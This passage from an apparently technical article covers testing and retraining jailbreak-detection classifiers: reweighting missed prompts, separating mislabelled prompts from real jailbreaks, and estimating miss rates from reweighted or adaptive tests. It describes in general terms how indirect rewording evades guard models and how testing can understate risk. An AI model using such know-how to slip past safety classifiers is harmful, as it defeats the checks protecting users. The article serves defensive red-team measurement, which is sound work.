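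SmoothBoost may also need many more rounds than AdaBoost. If each classifier has a weighted error of 0.3, SmoothBoost is guaranteed to bring the vote's error below 10% within 559 rounds, while AdaBoost is guaranteed to do so within 27. Blanc and colleagues also proved that, on some problems, boosting with capped weights needs about 1/γ² times as many examples as training a single weak classifier, where γ is the weak classifier's edge over guessing. For γ = 0.2, that is roughly 25 times as many.

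Developers who retrain one guard model rather than building a long series can cap each prompt's weight without running the extra rounds. They don't get SmoothBoost's guarantee, but they wouldn't have had AdaBoost's either. A real jailbreak that reaches a cap of 0.01 still gets ten times the effort it would get if all prompts were weighted equally.

### Giving up on errors that persist

A cap limits the weight of an example that is repeatedly missed, but never lowers it. BrownBoost, which Freund (2001) introduced in *An Adaptive Version of the Boost by Majority Algorithm*, eventually lowers the weight. The developer decides in advance how long boosting will run, using a setting that roughly corresponds to the expected share of wrong labels. A missed example gains weight at first, then loses it once the example is so far from being classified correctly that the remaining time is unlikely to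 be enough to correct it.

BrownBoost's penalty isn't convex, so Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to it. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support BrownBoost's tolerance of randomly flipped labels, and proposes a rule of thumb for choosing its settings. BrownBoost is harder to run than AdaBoost because each round requires solving a differential equation. The larger problem for a safety team is that BrownBoost gives up on prompts that the classifiers keep getting wrong, so it would drop a jailbreak that every classifier misses along with the mislabelled prompts.

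*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) sets aside the examples with the highest losses, a fixed share of each training batch, and applies worst-case weighting to the rest. The design follows from tests of methods that, like WARDEN, train on the worst-case weighting of the data. These methods were unstable on a data set about criminal reoffending, but became stable after the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, chosen for their high losses. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made the methods unstable again but hurt ordinary training only slightly.

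In one test, which is close to a safety classifier's job, the researchers trained models to recognise toxic comments and measured accuracy on the worst of 16 overlapping groups of comments. That accuracy was 64.6% with ordinary training, 63.9% with one kind of worst-case weighting, and 68.0% when DORO was added to that weighting. Average accuracy was 92.0%, 89.1% and 90.5% respectively. The worst-group gain is uncertain because those figures have margins of 2 to 4 points and the researchers used the group labels to choose the best settings.

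DORO depends on choosing the right share of examples to drop. In theory, this share should be at least as large as the share of outliers in the data, such as mislabelled examples. In a test on photographs of faces, dropping 0.5% gave the best worst-group accuracy, and dropping much more lowered both worst-group and average accuracy.

The fraction to drop is hard to choose when a safety classifier is good, because it makes few errors. Suppose that ten of the 20 apparent misses have wrong labels and ten are real. Dropping the 1% of the pool with the highest losses removes ten prompts, and about five of them will be real misses if the real misses have losses as high as the mislabelled prompts. Dropping 2% removes all 20 and leaves only prompts that the classifier already blocks. Trimming was less risky in the toxicity test because the model from ordinary training misclassified about 8% of the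 comments, so dropping 1% or 2% would have left most of the errors.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes DORO more generally. DORO's algorithm has no proof that it converges, and its filtering can fail even on a task as simple as estimating an average from contaminated data.

### Weighting attack families

Testers can also weight attack families and divide each family's weight equally among its prompts. Suppose the pool has 20 families of 50 prompts each, with all ten real misses in one family and the ten wrong labels spread one in each of ten others. If testers weight each family by its number of apparent misses, the weak family gets half the effort and each of the ten others gets 5%. A mislabelled prompt then has a weight of 0.05/50 = 0.001, the same as under even testing. The ten wrong labels together get 1% of the effort, compared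 with 25% after AdaBoost's first update and 10% with the cap.

This works because wrong labels rarely occur together, while a real weakness usually shows up in several prompts. The method fails when that isn't true. A real jailbreak that is the only miss in its family would also get a weight of 0.001, so testers would give it no emphasis. Annotators who mislabel harmless requests because of their topic, as in *CourtGuard*'s audit, can make a whole family look weak. The nine families without an apparent miss would get no tests unless the testers set a minimum, as in the one-in-ten rule.

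There seems to be no published test of family weights on a safety classifier. Zhai and colleagues suggest extending DORO's trimming to methods that weight known groups, but leave this to future work.

### Telling hard prompts from mislabelled ones

Tracking a classifier's predictions during training can help somewhat to distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) did this with a model trained on medical images. The model's predictions tended to agree with the label only some of the time for hard but correctly labelled images, and mostly disagreed throughout training for mislabelled ones. The model's uncertainty at a given moment was a poorer guide because it could be similar for both kinds of image.

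Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, also found that the whole training record is useful. The most reliable method they compared averages the model's predicted probabilities over all of training, then checks how far the given label scores below the strongest alternative. Predictions from the end of training can mislead, because by then the model may have memorised the wrong labels. No method was best in every test, and the tests used images and tabular data, not prompts.

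A developer could therefore keep each prompt's scores from every stage of training. If the classifier blocks a prompt at some stages and passes it at others, the label is probably right, and the prompt can keep its extra weight. If the classifier passes it at every stage, the label may be wrong, or the prompt may be a jailbreak that this kind of classifier can't recognise. The scores can't distinguish those two cases, so someone has to read the prompt.

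A reviewer could also rewrite the request in blunt terms and run it through the classifier. Karne's results showed that a guard model can catch a blunt request and miss an indirect one with the same aim. If the classifier blocks the blunt version of a prompt it keeps missing, the original probably hides a harmful aim. If it passes both versions, a wrong label is more likely, although the classifier could also be failing to detect harm across the whole subject. The check only works if the rewrite adds no harm that wasn't in the original. It is untested, but it gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the original wording.

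### When to relabel and when to discard

Prompts can also be sent for review when their weight reaches the cap. With a cap of 0.01, at most 100 prompts can be at the cap at once, and one person working at the pace of Ferrao's students could read them all in a little over an hour and a half. AdaBoost's first update would bring all 20 apparent misses to the cap, so they would be reviewed immediately. With weighted errors of 0.3, a prompt missed every time would reach the cap after five rounds.

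Guo recommends relabelling the images that many classifiers get wrong before treating the rest as hard. In one of his experiments, at least 50 of 66 classifiers misclassified each of 5,735 ImageNet images. Two separate relabelling projects agreed that 444 of these images showed only the object named in the label. A group of 36 other models averaged 44% accuracy on those 444, so discarding every suspicious image would have removed correctly labelled images that were still difficult.

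An automated second judge can catch some of the wrong labels. Guo used two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On images that classifiers had got wrong, half of which were mislabelled, the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong. If they did as well on 20 apparent misses, ten of them mislabelled, they would reject about eight labels, of which about seven would be wrong and one would belong to a real miss. About three of the 12 remaining prompts would still have wrong labels.

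The judges did much worse on the hand-picked pictures of ImageNet-A, where they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found. An automated judge may therefore add little once people have checked the prompts. In a separate check, the annotator also missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels but did not reject any correct ones.

Relabelling a prompt is riskier than discarding it. Suppose the judges wrongly reject the "harmful" label on a real jailbreak. If the developers discard the prompt, the classifier doesn't learn from it, but if they relabel it "harmless", the classifier learns to let it through. A person should therefore confirm any change from "harmful" to "harmless" before the developers train on the prompt.

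With that safeguard, relabelling is usually better when real misses are scarce, because it keeps them and makes the mislabelled prompts useful for training. A harmless prompt that an annotator mistook for a harmful one is a good example of what the classifier should allow, and the DARWIN experiments showed that a guard raises more false alarms when its training data lacks such examples.

Discarding suspect prompts makes more sense when data is plentiful. Pickler and colleagues note that removing suspected errors often helps training even if detection is imperfect, because wrong labels can do more harm than the extra data does good. It is also reasonable to discard a machine-written variant whose aim is unclear, since the test loop can easily produce another. If reviewers disagree about a prompt because the policy is ambiguous, the prompt should stay out of training until someone settles the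 policy.

If the reviewer confirms that a persistent miss is a real jailbreak, removing the cap would probably not fix it, because more weight on a single prompt mainly encourages the classifier to memorise it. The developers can instead write many new examples of the same kind, as Sangfor did, along with harmless prompts that resemble them. If the classifier still can't separate the two, it may need different information, such as the reply as well as the prompt. Until the classifier catches the jailbreak, testers should keep it on a list of known failures, whatever weight the algorithm gives it.

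## What failure rate can be reported from reweighted tests, and when can testing stop?

The raw failure rate from reweighted tests mostly reflects the weights, so testers shouldn't report it as the classifier's failure rate. They can correct it if they know each prompt's chance of being drawn, but the corrected figure may be less precise than one from testing with equal weights. The best evidence for stopping is a separate random sample not used for searching or training. It can put an upper bound on the classifier's failure rate for prompts from the same source, but not for prompts that a new attacker might invent.

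### Undoing the weights

After AdaBoost's first update, the 20 apparent misses in the example pool have a weight of 0.025 each, so they account for half of the total weight. A tester who draws prompts by weight and runs them through the unchanged classifier will record a failure rate of about 50%. The failure rate in the unweighted pool is 2%, or less if some of the labels are wrong.

Importance weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. The tester multiplies each result by the prompt's chance of being drawn under even testing, divided by its actual chance of being drawn. For a missed prompt, this is 0.001/0.025 = 0.04, and for a blocked prompt it is about 1.96. If 100 of 200 draws are missed prompts, the corrected rate is 100 × 0.04/200, or 2%.

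In a test loop, the sampling weights change after every result, so testers have to record each prompt's probability of being drawn when they draw it. Variants the loop adds to the pool get an importance weight of zero, because uniform sampling from the original 1,000 prompts would never draw them.

### When the correction makes the estimate worse

The testers in that example had run every prompt, so they already knew the answer. Importance weighting is more useful for results they don't yet know, such as those of new variants. With the success rates assumed earlier, a variant of a prompt drawn evenly from the example pool gets through 0.69% of the time (0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5%). Giving half of 200 tests to the missed prompts raises the expected raw rate to 5.25%, and importance weighting brings it back to 0.69%.

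Any single run could still be far off, because one success from a blocked seed adds almost 1 percentage point to the corrected estimate, while the ten or so successes from missed seeds together add only about 0.2 points. About 61% of the time, there will be no success from a blocked seed, and the testers will report roughly 0.2%. If there is one such success, they will report about 1.2%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that explains the problem:

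variance = (μ²/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r*]

Here μ is the true failure rate, *N* is the number of tests, and *r* is the share of tests that fail under the altered sampling. χ² measures how much the altered sampling distorts the mix of failures, and is zero if every failure becomes more likely by the same factor.

Under even testing, *r* is 0.69%, so the first term in the brackets is 144 and the second is zero. Giving half the tests to missed seeds cuts the first term to 18 but raises the second to 184, because missed seeds now supply 95% of the successes instead of 29%. The variance is about 40% higher than under even testing, even though the testers found more than seven times as many successes. Giving missed seeds about 8% of the tests would produce the most precise estimate, but its variance would be only about a sixth lower than under even testing.

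If the testers gave all 200 tests to missed seeds, the corrected estimate would average 0.2%, and more tests allocated the same way would not raise that average to 0.69%, because importance weights can't account for failures that had no chance of being drawn. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) formally requires that any outcome possible under the original sampling also be possible under the altered sampling. The one-in-ten rule meets this requirement for a prompt pool and keeps every importance weight at 10 or below.

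Testers can check how uneven the importance weights are by calculating their effective sample size, which is about 104 for the 200 half-and-half tests. But Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't tell from the observed weights whether the sampling has missed an important kind of failure altogether.

### Failures too rare to sample directly

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million ordinary tests. Four studies from 2026 try to reduce the number of tests needed for language models. Three sample many replies to one fixed prompt, so they measure how often a prompt that usually gets a safe reply gets a harmful one by chance. Only the fourth, SCARCE, estimates a failure rate across a population of prompts.

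Angell's team makes an unsafe version of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They draw replies from the unsafe version, then weight each harmful reply by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. They report estimating probabilities of a harmful reply of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

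In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and generate many replies in parallel. At several checkpoints, their method groups similar partial replies, copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It splits each group's total weight among its members. For example, if one partial reply in 100 seems to be turning harmful, the method might replace that reply, which has a weight of 0.01, with ten copies that each have a weight of 0.001. The estimate is right on average with any grouping, but its precision depends on which grouping is used.

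Yang's team trains a copy of the model to fail more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They then draw new replies from the trained copy and correct them with importance weights.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a 1 in 100,000 event can be split into five successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The method uses the internal activations of Llama Guard 3 to score how close each exchange is to a jailbreak, and at each step it keeps roughly the closest tenth. The population is an imagined set of users, a small share of whom run an automated attack while the rest make harmless requests.

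| Study | What it samples | Saving over plain sampling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | 10 to 20 times fewer replies | Most estimates close to those from 10,000 plain samples |
| Liu and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | About 2 times fewer replies with the best groupings, for an event of about 1 in 80,000 | Average of 40 runs within 1% to 4%, but single runs varied by about 1.6 times the estimate |
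| Yang and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Over 800 times less computing, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million | 95% of estimates typically within a factor of 16 |
| Wang and colleagues | A population of prompts | No measured saving for jailbreaks | 2.6% on average, against reference rates uncertain by 27.9% |

The largest saving comes with a large error. For a true rate of 1 in 100 million, an error factor of 16 means an estimate could be anywhere from about 1 in 1.6 billion to 1 in 6 million. That may be enough to rank risks but not to certify that a rate is below a strict limit. Most of the events were also simple, such as a chosen word or word fragment appearing in the reply. Yang's team used these because it could calculate their true probabilities precisely, but a judge's verdict of "harmful" has no such reference value.

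Altered sampling can also do worse than plain sampling. In the weighted ensemble study's main story-writing test, grouping partial replies by harm score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling. The published spread for Angell's method in the same test implies that the method needed about 1.6 times as many. The best averages agree closely with the reference rate partly by luck, because that rate rests on only about 13 events in just over a million samples.

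Weighted ensemble sampling also helps safety testers if their definition of harm changes. When the researchers widened the definition after sampling, in a test with a different prompt, Angell's method underestimated the new rate by 58%. The weighted ensemble estimates were within 1% to 14% of it because the method had kept sampling all kinds of reply.

SCARCE's 2.6% error is less impressive than it looks because anyone could calculate the reference rate by multiplying the attack's measured success rate by an assumed share of attackers. The error also rose to about 42% when the researchers switched to another style of attack, and it fell to 2.93% only after they recalibrated the method on labelled examples of the new style. Under its assumptions, SCARCE guarantees with 95% confidence that its estimate is at most 20 times too high, even if the tester stops early. The guarantee doesn't limit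 underestimates, which are more dangerous for a safety team.

A team that screens replies with a safety classifier could use the methods that sample replies, counting a reply as a failure if it is harmful and the classifier passes it. The team would need access to the main model's internals or its word probabilities. Each result would apply to only one prompt, which matters because rewording a question can greatly change the failure rate. When Angell and colleagues had harmful questions reworded without any attempt at disguise, the chance of a harmful reply to one question rose from about 1 in a million to 19% for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

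The judge can also inflate these rates. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 questions once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge labeled at least one reply harmful for 74% of the questions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people disagreed with this judge on most of the replies it labeled harmful.

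Testers can combine estimates for many prompts to forecast the risk from new ones. If 1% of prompts have a dangerously high chance of drawing a harmful reply, the probability that 100 new prompts include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell's team made forecasts like this from 30% of 7,725 reworded questions, and the forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70%. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same question could appear in both groups. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

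### What a pool of past successes measures

Testers sometimes keep only the prompts that worked before, which is the extreme case of weighting. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, show how much this can change the failure rate. They used four known attacks to turn 200 harmful requests into prompts targeting four small models, then chose 500 of those prompts to test ten other models. Prompts chosen at random succeeded 53.1% of the time on average, compared with 81.8% for those chosen for breaking the most of the original four models.

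The 81.8% measures how well models withstand prompts that have already jailbroken other models. Importance weights can't convert it into the rate for the whole pool, because prompts outside the top 500 could not be selected. The 53.1% is closer to a rate for the whole pool, but it still depends on which four attacks supplied its prompts. Neither figure estimates how often jailbreaks succeed in ordinary use.

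Choosing prompts that had succeeded before also narrowed the test. It covered 77.5% of the 200 requests, down from 95%, and clearly distinguished 32 of 45 model pairs, down from 39. When the researchers instead took the most successful prompts for each request in turn, the test covered every request and distinguished 38 pairs, with a success rate of 73.3%.

A selected pool can still be useful for ranking models. When the researchers changed the size of the pool, removed a family of models from the selection process, or replaced all the prompts, an average of only 2.4 of the 45 pairs of models changed order. But they always favoured prompts that had succeeded before, so the comparison doesn't show whether a random selection would rank the models the same way.

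Using a selected pool to compare a classifier with its own replacement is riskier. A pool made of the first version's misses gives that version a failure rate of 100%, so almost any replacement will look better. The second classifier in the earlier boosting example would look like a 75% improvement on the selected pool, although it missed more than five times as many prompts overall.

### What a run without failures shows

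Suppose developers repair the classifier, testers draw 300 new harmful prompts at random, and the classifier blocks them all. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 1%. A classifier with a higher miss rate would block all 300 less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%.

The same calculation works for any number of tests *n*. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 tests.

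The tests have to be independent. If the 300 prompts were 50 rewordings each of six requests, and the classifier always treated rewordings of a request alike, the testers would in effect have run only six tests, and the limit would be about 39% instead of 1%. The 1,000 prompts in the original pool no longer count as tests once developers have trained on the ones the classifier missed, however many of them the repaired classifier blocks.

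### Estimating what is still undiscovered

The rule of three applies when testers have found nothing. If they are still finding jailbreaks, they may want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimate for this kind of question while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War:

chance that the next test reveals a new kind = (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests)

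If one test were removed at random, its kind would be missing from the remaining tests only when that kind had appeared exactly once. The formula works because it gives the chance of picking such a test. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the estimate on simulated code keys. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.401. The share of the next 1,000 messages with a key not seen in the first 2,000 was 0.412.

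Suppose testers run 1,000 variants of evenly drawn prompts, and 30 get through. These 30 belong to eight attack families, three of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new family is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so the testers should expect to run about 330 more tests to find one. If each test and its review cost $2, finding the next family would cost about $670. The team can use this figure to decide whether to continue.

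The estimate is zero if every family has appeared at least twice, even though unseen families may remain. It measures the chance of finding a new family but not how harmful that family might be. It also depends on how testers define a family, because dividing the same 30 jailbreaks more finely would produce more families seen only once and a higher estimate.

The Good–Turing estimate can also be far too high when one test reveals several new kinds at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the hundredth test reaches more than 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper instead uses the share of tests that reach at least one piece of code no other test reached, which is 0.03. On real programs, this version's median error was one-fifth that of the standard estimate.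 The standard estimate was usually too high and would have led a tester to waste about seven times as much time before stopping. A red team should likewise count a prompt that combines three new disguises once instead of three times.

### Why adaptive testing undermines both estimates

Both estimates assume that the chance of each result stays the same from test to test, as does *STADS* (2018), the framework behind their use in software testing. Adaptive testing breaks this assumption because testers use what they learn to make later tests more likely to succeed.

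The toy program described earlier crashes only on "bad!". Once the fuzzer has saved an input with the first three characters right, a crash becomes far more likely. A tester who counted only crashes would see a long run without a crash and conclude that the risk was low, even though it had just risen.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk that remains in an adaptive campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have to test for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls that low.

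The same could happen with prompts. Suppose a red team runs 3,000 tests without a success, and only the last 50 use a newly discovered disguise that works 2% of the time. There is a 36% chance that all 50 fail. The rule of three would then give a limit of 0.1%, although the team's next test has a 2% chance of succeeding.

Weighting can also lower the Good–Turing estimate without any change in the classifier. In the earlier example where variants never left their seed's family, giving half the tests to the known misses would lower the estimate from about 0.49% to 0.25% per test, only because the team runs more tests on a family it already knows. Importance weights would correct this in the example, because the chance of drawing each seed is known, but they can't correct for a tester who has learned to write better variants.

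Böhme and colleagues developed new estimators for adaptive fuzzing, but nobody appears to have tested them on prompts. Lee and Böhme's estimator also reduced error in adaptive fuzzing, by up to a factor of ten compared with the standard estimate. Both approaches rely on the fuzzer recording which parts of a program each input reaches, and a safety classifier provides no equally clear record.

### A random sample kept apart

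A red team can avoid adaptive bias by measuring the failure rate on prompts that played no part in the search. The team sets aside a random sample of harmful prompts from the source it wants to describe before the search begins, and doesn't use the sample to choose seeds, train the classifier or set its threshold. The adaptive search can then use any weights that help it find jailbreaks, because the reported rate doesn't depend on them. Yang's team similarly draws fresh replies for its final estimate instead of reusing those from training.

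If the classifier misses 6 of 3,000 prompts in the sample, the estimated miss rate is 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.43%. With so few misses, a person can check the label on each one before the team publishes the figure. The sample should also include harmless prompts so the team can report the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Under the one-in-ten rule, a tenth of the loop's draws ignore the weights, so they form a small random sample. But a run of 200 tests contains only about 20 of these draws. Even if the classifier blocked them all, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 14%, so a useful random sample needs additional tests set aside for it.

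Collecting enough harmful prompts can be difficult. If 1 in 1,000 requests to a product is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 requests will contain about three harmful ones, far too few to measure a miss rate. A team could collect more by sampling requests with high classifier scores more often and using importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. It would still have to read some low-scoring requests, because the harmful requests that the classifier misses are among them. Each miss would get a large importance weight, so the estimate could be imprecise.

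Once developers have trained on a sample's misses, the team also needs a new sample for the next test. Even with new samples, repeated attempts can produce a misleading pass. A classifier with a 1% miss rate has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 prompts in a sample. If developers make ten repairs that leave the miss rate unchanged and test each on a new sample, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A team that expects up to ten attempts can allow for this by requiring the classifier to block about 530 prompts without a miss each time, instead of 300.

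The team should therefore choose the acceptable miss rate, the sample size and the number of attempts before testing starts. It can stop checking a version of the classifier when the upper limit on the miss rate from the random sample is below the acceptable rate and the adaptive search is finding new families too rarely to justify continuing. If the search has just found a new family, a random sample with no misses isn't a reason to stop, because the sample may not contain any prompts from that family.

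The rule of three bounds the miss rate only for the source of prompts that the testers sampled. A new attacker's prompts don't come from that source, so no sample size can bound the miss rate on them. A classifier could have a true miss rate below 0.1% on every existing source of prompts and still miss a new disguise every time. An attacker who found that disguise could use it repeatedly, so the miss rate on that attacker's prompts could be close to 100%.
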